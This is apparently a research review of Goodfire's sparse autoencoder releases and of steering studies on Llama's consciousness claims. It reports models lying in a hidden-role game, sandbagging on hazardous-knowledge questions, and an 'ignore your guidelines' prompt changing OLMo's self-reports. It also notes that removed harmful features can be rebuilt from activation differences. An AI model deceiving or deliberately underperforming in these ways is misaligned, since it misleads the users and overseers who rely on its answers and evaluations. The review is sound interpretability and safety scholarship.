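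To check whether the features affect honesty more generally, Berg and colleagues steered Llama as it answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A judge model rated 44% of answers truthful with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. The share of truthful answers was higher with suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

The features therefore affect much more than talk of consciousness. But the judge could only call an answer "truthful" or "deceptive", so it had to count honest mistakes, such as repeating a misconception, as deception. Berg and colleagues don't report a score for unsteered Llama, but 44% looks low for a model of this size, so both settings may have made Llama less accurate. Goodfire's pirate feature, which has nothing to do with deception, also made Llama get facts wrong when raised too far. Since Goodfire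 found that raising a feature usually has more effect than lowering it, many unrelated features might show the same gap.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested features labelled as deception on actual lies. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the transcript of a party game in which it secretly led one team and the other players were demanding to know its role. Llama lied, and it kept lying when the researchers set features with deception labels to −1 or +1 in Goodfire's dashboard. These included "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", one of the six features that Berg and colleagues used. By contrast, lowering a banana feature stopped Llama from mentioning bananas.

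The study ran only 2 to 30 trials per model and did not report how often models lied at each strength, so it could have missed a modest effect. In the main version of the game, the model was also told to play ruthlessly to win, so lying was a way of following instructions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found differences between the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B, so a feature might control one and not the other.

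DeLeeuw and colleagues also looked at which features were active during lies, but only in a Gemma model with a different dictionary. Four features with labels about deception or misinformation were inactive in most of that model's lies. The researchers had more success in a separate test on insider trading, where they ignored the labels and compared average activations from Goodfire's dictionaries. These differed visibly between answers that went ahead with a trade and answers that refused. For the smaller Llama, the most distinctive features were mostly about securities and trading, so they may reflect the subject of the answers rather than their dishonesty.

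Berg later found another reason to be careful with labels. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered Llama 3.3 70B towards manipulative and callous personality traits with two sets of three features. They found one set by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic", and the other by contrasting answers that Llama had written in a ruthless persona and a kind one. Both scores in the table run from 1 to 5, and higher means darker:

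| Steering | Personality questionnaire | Choices in imagined situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Features found by label, at +0.4 | 2.96 | 1.33 |
| Features found by contrast, at +0.4 | 3.31 | 2.15 |

The features found by label changed how Llama described itself but not what it chose to do. An answer to a question about consciousness is also a self-description, so such features may be able to change it without affecting anything deeper.

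None of the features in either set changed Llama's answers in a game where it could send another player a misleading message. Berg and Lulla conclude that deception is separate from the other traits. But a prompt to act like a Machiavellian, which raised both scores in the table to more than 4.6, didn't change those answers either, so the game may be a poor test of deception.

Labels about honesty are sometimes right. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget something, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have complied. When they raised a feature for openness and honesty, it gave an accurate answer. But even features that researchers identify from a model's behaviour can have unpredictable effects. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), lowering ten features of a small Qwen model removed deception from every deceptive answer. Raising the same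 ten made 21% of the honest answers deceptive but also made half of the deceptive ones honest.

### Can steering expose deliberate underperformance?

An informal experiment with Goodfire's dictionary tried to undo sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. It used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama 3.3 70B got 58.6% right normally and 15.6% when its system prompt told it to underperform. The experimenters then steered the underperforming model with 15 hand-picked features, one of which had a label that sounds like a definition of sandbagging: "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". They measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

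$$\text{recovery} = \frac{a_{\text{steered}} - a_{\text{sandbagging}}}{a_{\text{normal}} - a_{\text{sandbagging}}}$$

where each $a$ is an accuracy. Features related to sandbagging or to being tested recovered more than most unrelated features, but about as much as features for expertise and truthfulness. Raising a feature for Japanese emoticons also helped, and the experimenters couldn't explain why. Adding a few sentences to the prompt, telling Llama that this was real use and not a test, was effective too.

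The emoticon result may simply reflect random guessing. The questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random gets 25% right, more than the sandbagging model's 15.6%. That would count as a recovery of (25 − 15.6) ÷ (58.6 − 15.6), or about 22%. Any edit that disrupts Llama enough to stop it avoiding the right answers can therefore appear to uncover a hidden ability. Only recovery well above 22% would suggest that the ability was there. The experimenters acknowledge that their steering may have acted as "more targeted noise". They compared the features with a few unrelated ones they had picked themselves, but not with a random direction at the same layer, a comparison that a reader of the write-up requested.

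### What else could change the answers?

When Berg and colleagues amplified the features, Llama answered no and added that it was "simply simulating responses", that its words were "a fabrication of awareness", and that it was built to maintain an illusion. These answers are about pretence, as are the features' labels. Amplification may have made Llama write about pretending, which would read as a denial when the question is whether it is conscious.

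The word "suppression" may also be misleading, because it suggests that Llama was being deceptive and that steering stopped it. Berg and colleagues steered by adding a multiple of the feature's direction, and they don't report whether the features were active when unsteered Llama denied being conscious. If a feature was inactive and its usual maximum is 10, setting it to zero would change nothing, but a strength of −0.6 would still push the residual stream by 6 in the opposite direction. The encoder never produces negative activations, so the label doesn't describe what that push does.

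Berg and colleagues ran two controls to rule out other explanations. In the first, they replaced the opening with a request for a history of the Roman Empire, a request for ideas about consciousness, or nothing. Llama produced no claims of consciousness in 20 trials of each combination of opening and steering direction. Suppression is therefore unlikely to just make Llama answer yes to everything.

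It doesn't show that the features act only during self-reference, though. After the original opening, suppression multiplied the odds of a claim by about 56:

$$\frac{0.96/0.04}{0.30/0.70} = 56$$

If unsteered Llama claimed to be conscious in one of every 1,000 answers after the Roman history, the same multiplication would raise the rate to only about 5%. At that rate, about a third of 20-trial sets would contain no claims of consciousness. Llama's own earlier text also matters. Before the question, Llama writes a passage about present focus, and suppression might just make it continue in that style, with answers such as "Yes. I am here. Now." After a history of Rome, it would have no such style to continue.

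In the other control, Berg and colleagues steered Llama on prompts for violent, toxic, sexual, politically biased and self-harm content, which safety training discourages. If suppression weakened safety training in general, it should have produced more of this content. Average scores with suppression stayed between 1 and 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is some evidence against that explanation. But Llama's training against violent content may be much harder to overcome than its habit of denying consciousness. Berg and colleagues describe no systematic effect from amplification, but it had some effect on toxicity, which scored 2.05 with amplification and 1.00 with suppression.

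A direction unrelated to honesty can also change a model's answers about consciousness. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes directions that separate answers claiming consciousness from answers denying it. Adding these directions shifted the self-reports of three smaller Llama and Gemma models. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) objects that a direction built this way represents a tendency to give one kind of answer, not a state that the answer describes. A researcher could build the same kind of direction for Llama 3.3 70B and check whether the six features overlap with it.

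### Are the denials insincere?

If Llama's denials are insincere, its activations might show that it represents them as false. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, looked for this with classifiers that predict the true answer to a yes-or-no question from a model's activations. They trained the classifiers on questions with known answers. In some training examples, they told the model to say yes or no regardless of the truth, so that the classifiers would learn to distinguish the true answer from the one the model was about to give.

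They then asked 51 questions about consciousness, with and without an opening like the one Berg and colleagues used. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B and their most reliable classifier:

| Who the questions are about | Opening | Model's probability of "yes" | Classifier's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | None | 22% | 20% |
| The model | Self-referential | 45% | 22% |
| Humans | None | 96% | 98% |
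| Humans | Self-referential | 62% | 54% |

Without the opening, the classifier agreed with the model's denials. It could also detect some false denials, such as when models denied knowing about hacking or fraud. With the opening, the model answered yes about twice as often, but the classifier's estimate hardly moved. The opening therefore seems to have changed the model's answers but not what it represents as true. The last row makes this less convincing, because the opening also made the classifier uncertain whether humans are conscious, so the classifier may not work well when the opening is used.

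Kaiser and Enderby call their findings preliminary and did not steer the model. They suggest that steering might change what Llama represents as true rather than expose a lie. Running a classifier on Llama with and without suppressing the six features would test this. The denials would look insincere if the classifier returned yes before steering, but if it returned yes only afterwards, steering would have created the belief.

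Some researchers see the denials themselves as the problem. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) tests 115 models and argues that companies train them to misreport their own states. Šekrst traced the source of such denials in OLMo 2, a small open model with published training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in the example conversations that trained it as an assistant, but 0.28 times per billion in a sample of the web text it learned from first.

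But training also teaches models to say true things, so a denial that comes from training isn't necessarily false or insincere. Claims to be conscious also depend on training and wording. The finished OLMo model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers, but when Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. Before the last stages of training, the same request produced only 3 such claims. Šekrst concludes that neither the denials nor the claims are evidence about what the model is like inside. These models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger ones could differ.

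Berg and colleagues concede much of this. They don't claim that any current model is conscious, and they can't rule out that steering partly undoes a model's training to deny being conscious. They also note that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay, in which case roleplay features wouldn't activate. Šekrst thinks this is what happens.

### What should a steering study control for?

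Nobody seems to have published a replication of the consciousness experiment with the open weights. The most important thing to add would be a comparison with random features, which Berg and colleagues don't report. The random features should be about as active in normal use as the chosen ones, and steering should push the activations equally far. Using the same number on Ember's scale wouldn't ensure this, because that scale depends on each feature's maximum.

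For combined features, the comparison needs random groups of the same size. If the deception features had a larger effect than all of $N$ random groups, the probability of this happening by chance would be

$$p = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

so 19 groups would be enough for the usual 5% threshold and 99 for 1%. Such comparisons can go either way. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, removing 200 selected features had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of random groups. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave a model an artificial "pain" state that changed its behaviour, then tested whether it would report it. Compared with matched controls, the largest excess of reports was 2.2 percentage points.

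The study should also include as many unsteered answers as steered ones, and runs with the features set to zero. If zeroing the features left the denials unchanged, the features would not be producing them.

Questions with different correct answers would help to separate the explanations. After the same opening and with the features suppressed, one would expect:

| Question | If steering reveals a sincere belief in being conscious | If it favours "yes" | If it makes Llama describe itself as human |
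|---|---|---|---|
| Are you conscious? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do you lack any subjective experience? | No | Yes | No |
| Do you have a body? | No | Yes | Yes |

Berg and colleagues asked only the first kind of question, to which all three explanations predict the same answer.

A study that calls something a deception feature needs to test it on deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, name weak causal interventions as one reason researchers read too much into behaviour that looks deceptive. A suitable test would use facts that Llama reliably gets right and a situation that rewards it for misstating them. Suppressing the feature should make Llama lie less in that situation, and amplifying the feature should make Llama lie more. With either change, Llama should still answer the same questions correctly when it has no reason to lie.

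## What was open, what was withheld, and what was lost when the service closed?

A researcher running such a study today could still download Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, but would have to replace much of what Ember provided. The download contains the features' directions but not their labels, and Goodfire removed some features before releasing it. The R1 release has more supporting material, though few people have the hardware to run the model.

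### The two releases, item by item

The table compares what Goodfire listed on its model cards, file pages and announcements:

| Item | Llama 3.3 70B, January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One dictionary, with some features removed | Two dictionaries |
| Licence | Llama 3.3 Community License | MIT |
| Training data | LMSYS-Chat-1M, already public | Goodfire's own reasoning dataset, newly published, and OpenR1-Math, already public |
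| Labels | Only through Ember | Some in Goodfire's post, but no label file listed |
| Example texts | None listed | Databases of the strongest examples for each feature |
| Training code | None listed | None listed |
| Inference software | A notebook, and Ember to run the model | Code for loading the dictionaries |
| Steering tools | Ember | None listed |

Each dictionary has the same licence as its model. Goodfire released the R1 files under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell them freely. Anyone who uses the Llama dictionary has to accept Meta's licence, which forbids certain uses and requires the largest companies to ask Meta for permission. Because of these restrictions, the Llama dictionary isn't open source by the usual definition, although Goodfire used the term when it announced the Llama dictionaries. The restrictions rarely matter for academic research.

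The lack of labels is a bigger obstacle. Goodfire's model card refers readers to Ember for them, and Goodfire's repository has no label file. Someone with only the weights can see, for example, that feature 30277 is active on a passage, but has to work out what it represents. Sheshadri and colleagues did this by looking at the text in LMSYS-Chat-1M that activated the feature in the original Llama. That is practical for one feature, but not for all 65,536 in the dictionary.

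For Llama, a competent researcher could write replacement training code, because the design is simple and Goodfire described most of it. Collecting activations from R1 is harder. Goodfire used its own inference engine, the software that runs the model efficiently, and didn't list it as part of the release. With an efficient engine, Goodfire later collected 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking overnight instead of in about a year.

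### The features Goodfire removed

Goodfire wrote that it had filtered out features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before releasing Ember. McGrath and colleagues put the removals at about 3.5% of features in the 70B dictionary and 30% in the 8B one. If both dictionaries have 65,536 features, that is about 2,300 and 19,700 features respectively. The figures include dead features, whose removal doesn't affect users. Both dictionaries were trained on the same conversations, so one is unlikely to have had nearly nine times as many harmful features as the other. Most of the features removed from the 8B dictionary were probably dead.

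Goodfire seems to have blanked the removed features in the 70B file instead of deleting them. The released file is 4.3 gigabytes, the right size for all 65,536 features, whereas a file with 3.5% fewer features would be 4.1 gigabytes. A researcher could probably find the blanked features by looking for those whose weights are all zero.

If Goodfire's percentage is right, though, the removals account for at most about 2,300 of the roughly 4,000 features for which Jiang and colleagues found no label.

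According to McGrath and colleagues, most of the harmful features involved graphic descriptions of crime, which appear in some of the training conversations. They didn't think releasing the dictionaries would meaningfully affect risks from biology or persuasion, because Llama itself didn't seem capable enough.

The removals make the dictionary less useful for studying harmful behaviour. If a violent passage would have activated a removed feature, no other feature rises to take its place, because the encoder computes each feature separately. The removed feature's contribution instead becomes part of the reconstruction error, which doesn't appear in the list of active features. A researcher therefore can't conclude from the list that Llama has no such concept, and can't lower the feature to see whether Llama writes less violent text. A comparison of two chatbots' answers, like those Jiang and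 colleagues made, could also understate how much the answers differ in violent content. An unusually large reconstruction error on violent text would be a hint that something was missing.

Researchers can't easily tell where these gaps are, because Goodfire described the removed features only in broad categories. It left in some features for bad conduct, including the deception features that Berg and colleagues steered. Publishing the removed labels without their directions would have shown researchers what the dictionary can't detect, while giving little help to anyone who wanted to misuse it. Goodfire instead invites safety researchers to request the removed features by email and evaluates each request.

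The removal offers only limited protection. Anyone who can run Llama can record its average activations on violent and harmless passages, subtract one average from the other, and steer with the result. Removing the features makes casual misuse less convenient, especially through Ember, where a single search might otherwise have found them. For R1, Goodfire's model card and announcement mention no removals.

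### What it takes to run the models

To use a dictionary on new text, a researcher needs the model as well, and its parameters have to fit in memory. The amount of memory is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that store each one:

| What to load | Numbers to store | Bytes each | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, at 16 bits | 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB |
| Its dictionary | 1.07 billion | 4 | 4.3 GB |
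| DeepSeek R1, at 8 bits | 671 billion | 1 | 671 GB |
| Its maths dictionary | 0.41 billion | 4 (assumed) | 1.6 GB |

Two 80-gigabyte chips can hold Llama and its dictionary, with about 16 gigabytes left for processing text. R1 needs nine such chips. Its mixture-of-experts design saves a lot of computation but no memory, because different tokens use different experts and the researcher has to keep all of them in memory.

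Reading features takes less memory than steering with them. The Llama dictionary reads layer 50 of 80, which the later layers don't affect, so a researcher could load just the layers up to that point, about 88 gigabytes. For R1, the layers needed are the first 37 of 61, which take up roughly 410 gigabytes and would fit on eight 80-gigabyte chips. Steering requires the whole model, because the later layers turn the edited activations into text.

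Storing Llama's parameters in one byte each also halves the memory it needs. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, the follow-up to the auditing game described earlier, used this method on one rented chip with about 140 gigabytes of memory. Processing all 7,146 answers took 30 to 40 minutes. The lower precision changes the activations slightly, so anyone who relies on small differences between features should check that those differences also appear at 16 bits.

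### What the R1 databases can replace

Most researchers lack the hardware to run R1, and the databases of example texts partly make up for this. To find out what a feature responds to, a researcher normally runs the model on a large amount of text and saves the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Goodfire did this and published the results. Anyone with an ordinary computer can read the examples for a feature, search all of them for a phrase, or ask a language model to write the missing labels.

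The databases can't show how often a feature stays inactive when the behavior it seems to track occurs. Suppose 90 of a feature's 100 strongest examples involve backtracking. Those examples would look just as convincing if R1 had backtracked 5,000 times in the text they came from and the feature had been active only 300 of those times. To find the misses, a researcher would have to collect passages that contain backtracking and run R1 on them.

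### After the public interface closed

In April 2025 Goodfire added a note to its Ember announcement that said Ember had grown into "a general-purpose platform" and described the Llama service as an early application. In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its write-up of the Llama 3 preview: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." Goodfire didn't say there whether the wider platform would continue, so Ember may still exist in some form for its partners.

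How much the closure matters for published research depends on what each study used the service for:

| Study | What it used Goodfire's service for | What others can still repeat |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Finding 26 features | Steering and removing features, with public code |
| Berg and colleagues | Steering | The experiment, after converting the steering strengths |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues | Steering with deception features | The same, with the same conversion |
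| *Mind the Coherence Gap* | Testing Auto Steer | The plain prompting baseline |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Nothing | The whole feature analysis |
| *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* | Nothing | The whole analysis |

McKenzie and colleagues used Ember only to search for features. They ran the steering experiments themselves with software called vLLM-SAE. To remove a feature, they subtracted its current contribution:

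$$x \leftarrow x - f_k\,d_k$$

where $f_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ and $d_k$ is its direction. They also published a list of the 26 features, so others can repeat the removal experiment without Ember. A researcher who wanted to redo the search could compare each feature's average activation on matched and mismatched answers, but this might not find the same 26.

The consciousness experiment would take more work to repeat. Berg and colleagues gave their steering strengths on Ember's scale, which probably depended on each feature's maximum activation, and Goodfire doesn't list these maxima among the files it released. A researcher could estimate them by running Llama on LMSYS-Chat-1M, but the estimates would depend on the sample. If Goodfire's maximum for a feature was 10 and the new estimate is 8, a strength of −0.6 would change the activation by 4.8 instead of 6. Testing a wide range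 of strengths would largely solve this.

Running the experiment on a local copy of Llama would also avoid the filtering that Goodfire applied to its service's inputs and outputs to prevent misuse. If the filter blocked some of the worst answers to Berg and colleagues' violent, toxic and sexual prompts, their check for weakened safety training would have found fewer harmful answers than the model gave. Goodfire doesn't explain how the filter worked, so it may have made no difference, but a local run would settle the question.

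The original Llama 3 8B dictionary is a more complete loss, because it isn't on Goodfire's Hugging Face page. Much of what Goodfire has published about its method comes from that dictionary, including the tests of whether its labels could distinguish similar features. Others can try the same tests on the later Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, but if they get different results, they won't know whether Goodfire's original finding was wrong or the two dictionaries differ.

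### What Neuronpedia restored

Neuronpedia had started to offer some of the same functions for the 70B dictionary about three months before Goodfire's notice. It added the model "by popular demand" in November 2025, in time for researchers responding to reviewers at ICLR, a machine learning conference. According to the newsletter that announced this, *Neuronpedia's Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, users can submit their own text and see how active a given feature is, or which features are most active overall or on each token. Neuronpedia added steering on 22 November.

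At launch, each request could contain at most four prompts of 256 tokens. This was enough to try out an idea but inconvenient for a large study. The concealment analysis used 7,146 answers, some of them up to 512 tokens long, so it would have needed at least 1,787 requests.

Neuronpedia's list of functions doesn't include contrastive search, Auto Steer or edits that depend on the activity of another feature. A researcher could build a rough version of contrastive search from the activations Neuronpedia returns. Auto Steer would be harder to replace, because it also set the steering strengths.

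Neuronpedia has labels for many features, but their quality varies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled feature 65279 "running large models". The tokens this feature makes most likely include "model", "weights" and the Chinese word for "model", so the label seems roughly right. Gemini also labelled feature 45033 "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", which combines a fashion brand, the German for a set of teeth, electric bicycles and the French for trees. Neuronpedia gives no score for that label, so a visitor can't tell whether the feature has no clear meaning or the labeller missed it. Feature 44875 has no label. It could be one of the features that Goodfire blanked, or one that is rarely active.

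Rare features are a problem because the feature pages draw on only 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens. The average feature is active on about one token in 540, so it should appear about 2,400 times. A feature that is active on one token in a million should appear only about once, and if its appearances are independent, the chance that it doesn't appear at all is

$$e^{-1.28} \approx 0.28$$

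or 28%. For audits, some of the most useful features may be this rare.

In 2026 *Neuronpedia's Llama3.3-70B-IT* page still listed Goodfire's release, and visitors could search the dictionary by text or by token. They could also ask Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a new label for a feature. Relabeling may improve a label like the one about Burberry and trees, but it won't help much if the sample contains only one or two examples.

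## How far do commercial motives explain what Goodfire published?

Goodfire said it released its dictionaries to support research. When it launched Ember, it called the coming release part of its "commitment to research collaboration", and in January 2025 it wrote that it aimed "to accelerate progress in interpretability research". Goodfire gave no commercial reason in its announcements for releasing or withholding anything, so any commercial motive has to be inferred from what the company did and when. That inference is fairly strong for the missing Llama labels, reasonable for the end of the dictionary releases in August 2025, and much weaker for R1.

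### Customers, investors and OpenAI

Before Goodfire had published a dictionary, it launched Ember with three named early business partners: Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, and Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which both test AI models for safety problems. According to Goodfire, its partners were using Ember to raise scores on safety benchmarks, to extract scientific knowledge from specialised models, and to study how a model handles personal information.

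On 17 April 2025 Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round, led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The investors included Anthropic, whose published training recipe had been the starting point for the Llama dictionaries. Goodfire explained in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that the money would pay for more research and developing Ember "in partnership with customers". The company had previously raised only $7 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025).

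Goodfire raised $150 million in its next round, in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, describes a more selective business than the one that had opened Ember to the public. Goodfire now had a "model design environment", which it used for its own research and shared with customers, and it was taking on "a few select design partners". In the same month, it posted a notice that the Llama service had closed.

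Goodfire also sells Silico, a platform on which AI agents do machine learning research. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* lists a company price of $1,000 a month per user and says Goodfire's custom projects can easily reach seven figures. A million-dollar project would bring in about as much as 83 Silico users do in a year.

In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside organisations to work inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Goodfire's researchers will monitor and debug training runs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the main audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

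The same month, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times during the summer, when OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Another of The Information's articles, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, describes the talks as being about "a possible acquisition or partnership". Mowshowitz reports second-hand that Goodfire turned down the acquisition.

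The table sets these events beside what Goodfire published:

| Date | Business | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ember opens, with three named partners | Map of the 70B features |
| January 2025 | | Two Llama dictionaries |
| April 2025 | $50 million funding round | Two R1 dictionaries |
| May to August 2025 | Partnership with Radical AI on materials science | Dictionaries for SDXL Turbo, Evo 2 and gpt-oss-20b |
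| September and October 2025 | Collaboration on genomic medicine; Rakuten project made public | Method used for Rakuten |
| February 2026 | $150 million funding round; notice that the Llama service has closed | Account of the work on Kimi K2 Thinking |
| August 2026 | Talks with OpenAI during the summer | Activations from a robotics model |
| October and November 2026 | Agreement with OpenAI | Two works on neurons, with a browsable atlas |

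### What Goodfire published after August 2025

Goodfire has not added a dictionary to the six entries on its Hugging Face page since the one for gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. About a year later, it added a dataset with activations from a robotics model. The page does not list all of Goodfire's releases, since the company also uses GitHub, where it put the instructions for the R1 dictionaries.

Goodfire has kept publishing research. Between November 2025 and June 2026, it posted work on how models memorise text, on reducing hallucinations, on signs of Alzheimer's disease found by examining a biological AI model, and on detecting when a model identifies an interaction as a test. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. That project relied on training data and code that Ai2 had made public.

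So Goodfire kept sharing its work but stopped releasing dictionaries. At least two that it trained or described after August 2025, one for the Rakuten project and one for Kimi K2 Thinking, are missing from the page. Goodfire had already paid to train both, which is by far the most expensive part of making a dictionary. Uploading a few gigabytes costs almost nothing, although checking the features, writing documentation and answering questions would take staff time.

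### Free files and a hosted service

Few people can run a 70-billion-parameter model at home, so a free sparse autoencoder for such a model could attract users to a service that runs the model for them. A company with this plan would release sparse autoencoders for the models it hosts, leave out something users need, and direct them to the service for it.

In January 2025, Goodfire published the two dictionaries behind Ember but made their labels available only through Ember. In the announcement, it pointed researchers to example notebooks for Ember's software and invited readers who wanted to understand "your own AI models" to get in touch.

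The best evidence for this explanation is that Goodfire left out the labels, which would have been easy to include. If each label took 50 bytes, all 65,536 would fit in 3.3 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the weights. Goodfire may instead have left them out because it expected to keep improving them, and a service always shows the latest version. It also doesn't seem to have guarded them closely, since Jiang and colleagues found labels for most of the features.

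Commercial motives explain other releases poorly. The smaller Llama model runs on a single chip, so its users had much less need for a hosted service. R1 is so hard to run that it would have been the ideal advertisement for such a service, yet Goodfire listed no hosted version with the release. Instead, it uploaded its databases of examples, which make a hosted service less necessary.

Publishing the weights also let others compete with Ember. Neuronpedia added the 70B dictionary because researchers wanted someone to host it. Goodfire closed Ember, which suggests that this demand wasn't worth much money to the company. By then, its income probably came mostly from partners with their own models.

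### Reputation and hiring

Publishing dictionaries for well-known models also lets a young company show what it can do. The 2025 releases are quite close to what Goodfire would have done if it published mainly for its reputation, which is to pick famous models, claim firsts, cover several fields and spend little time on the files afterwards.

The timing may also point to commercial motives. Goodfire replaced the faulty R1 dictionary on 17 April 2025, the day it announced the $50 million round. In that announcement, it promised "research previews" in image processing, advanced reasoning models and scientific modelling. Going by the dates on Hugging Face, the R1 dictionaries came out that month, those for the image generator SDXL Turbo in May and those for the DNA model Evo 2 in June.

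But the R1 files can't have persuaded investors who had already committed, unless Goodfire had shown them the work privately. The funding announcement doesn't mention the open dictionaries. It emphasises that the team includes people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that its researchers helped to develop sparse autoencoders, and that the Arc Institute praised Goodfire's work on Evo 2. The February 2026 announcement also leaves out the dictionaries. It highlights a method that halved a model's hallucinations and the Alzheimer's result, which Goodfire had published a week earlier.

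Hiring is also a plausible motive, because interpretability is a small field and researchers deciding where to work can judge a company by its public work. Goodfire announced a fellowship programme in October 2025, and its funding announcement four months later ends with an appeal for applicants. Neither announcement connects recruitment to the sparse autoencoders.

Almost any publication can help a company's reputation, so concern for reputation explains why Goodfire published something, but not why it left out the labels and a reconstruction score for the 70B dictionary. Including them would probably have impressed researchers more, unless the score was poor.

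### Was client work confidential?

If confidentiality explained what Goodfire published, it would publish the dictionaries from its own projects and withhold those it made for clients. Goodfire described its Rakuten project at length, so that project provides the most detailed test of this.

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages before its AI agent processed them. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the filter. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B processes each message alongside Rakuten's main model. A dictionary of 32,768 features converts the activations at layer 12 into feature activations, and a small classifier uses these to identify the tokens that belong to personal details.

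Goodfire could not train the classifiers on private messages, so it trained them on invented ones. The evaluation included real messages from Rakuten. Classifiers that used the dictionary's features kept working much better on real messages than those that used raw activations. They also cost between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as asking a large model to check each message, with similar accuracy.

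Goodfire's comparison of its classifier with the same Llama model's written answers is less informative, because the classifier had been trained on labelled examples of the task. The classifier had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% for the written answers. A smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned on the task found as many complete personal details as the dictionary method, and did better when partial matches also counted. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that a dictionary is more flexible because a company can train it once and then add cheap classifiers for new tasks.

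Rakuten deployed the system, and Goodfire used the project as a case study to sell Ember. Goodfire published the layer, the width, the training text and the design of the dictionary, but the dictionary is not on its Hugging Face page.

Goodfire may have withheld the dictionary for commercial reasons. Rakuten could have paid for exclusive use, or Goodfire could have wanted to sell the same dictionary to other clients, but neither company has said so. Privacy doesn't explain the decision, because Goodfire trained the dictionary on a public model with public web text in English and Japanese, and had no access to Rakuten's real messages when it trained the classifiers.

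Goodfire's choices about which dictionaries to publish also don't match the division between client work and its own projects. It published the one for Evo 2, which it had studied with a partner, the Arc Institute. It didn't publish the one for Kimi K2 Thinking, although the model has open weights and Goodfire named no client for that work.

Client work could have ended the releases in a simpler way, by leaving Goodfire with fewer dictionaries worth releasing and less time to prepare them. Outsiders can't record the activations of a closed model, so a dictionary for one is almost useless to them, even if the client agrees to publish it.

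### Safety

Goodfire explicitly explained only one gap in its releases, the features missing from the Llama dictionaries, and it cited safety as the reason. McGrath and colleagues also promised to develop safety evaluations as the company worked on larger models, and to base a "Responsible Scaling Plan" on those evaluations.

Goodfire seems to have been less careful with R1, even though it was the more capable model. It released the general and maths dictionaries under a permissive licence and did not mention removing any features. If safety had limited the later releases too, Goodfire should have become more careful as the models improved.

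Safety is a better explanation for the missing Kimi dictionary. McGrath and colleagues' argument that Llama wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous gets weaker with every new generation of open models, though Goodfire hasn't said that it withheld the Kimi dictionary for this reason. Safety is a poor explanation for the missing Rakuten dictionary, because Goodfire had already published one for the chat version of the same small Llama model.

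### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Goodfire may have stopped publishing dictionaries because it lost interest in the method. If so, it would have stopped training them at about the same time and moved to something else.

In March 2025, about three weeks before Goodfire released its R1 autoencoders, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders less priority after negative results on practical tasks. They had used dictionary features to classify whole prompts. According to Goodfire's summary, these classifiers did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data than classifiers trained on raw activations. That is a serious problem for safety monitoring, which has to deal with cases nobody anticipated. It is also a reason not to pay for a dictionary, since a classifier on raw activations doesn't need one.

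Despite these doubts, Goodfire released dictionaries for four more models after DeepMind's announcement, and in October 2025 it used the Rakuten results to argue that earlier studies might have underestimated the method. It suggested several reasons for the different outcome. The change from invented to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier tests. Its dictionary was only eight times as wide as its input activations, compared with 32 times in most earlier work, and narrower dictionaries may split concepts into fewer pieces. The task also required labeling single tokens instead of whole prompts. Finally, much of the text was in Japanese, and the dictionary gave no advantage on English text alone.

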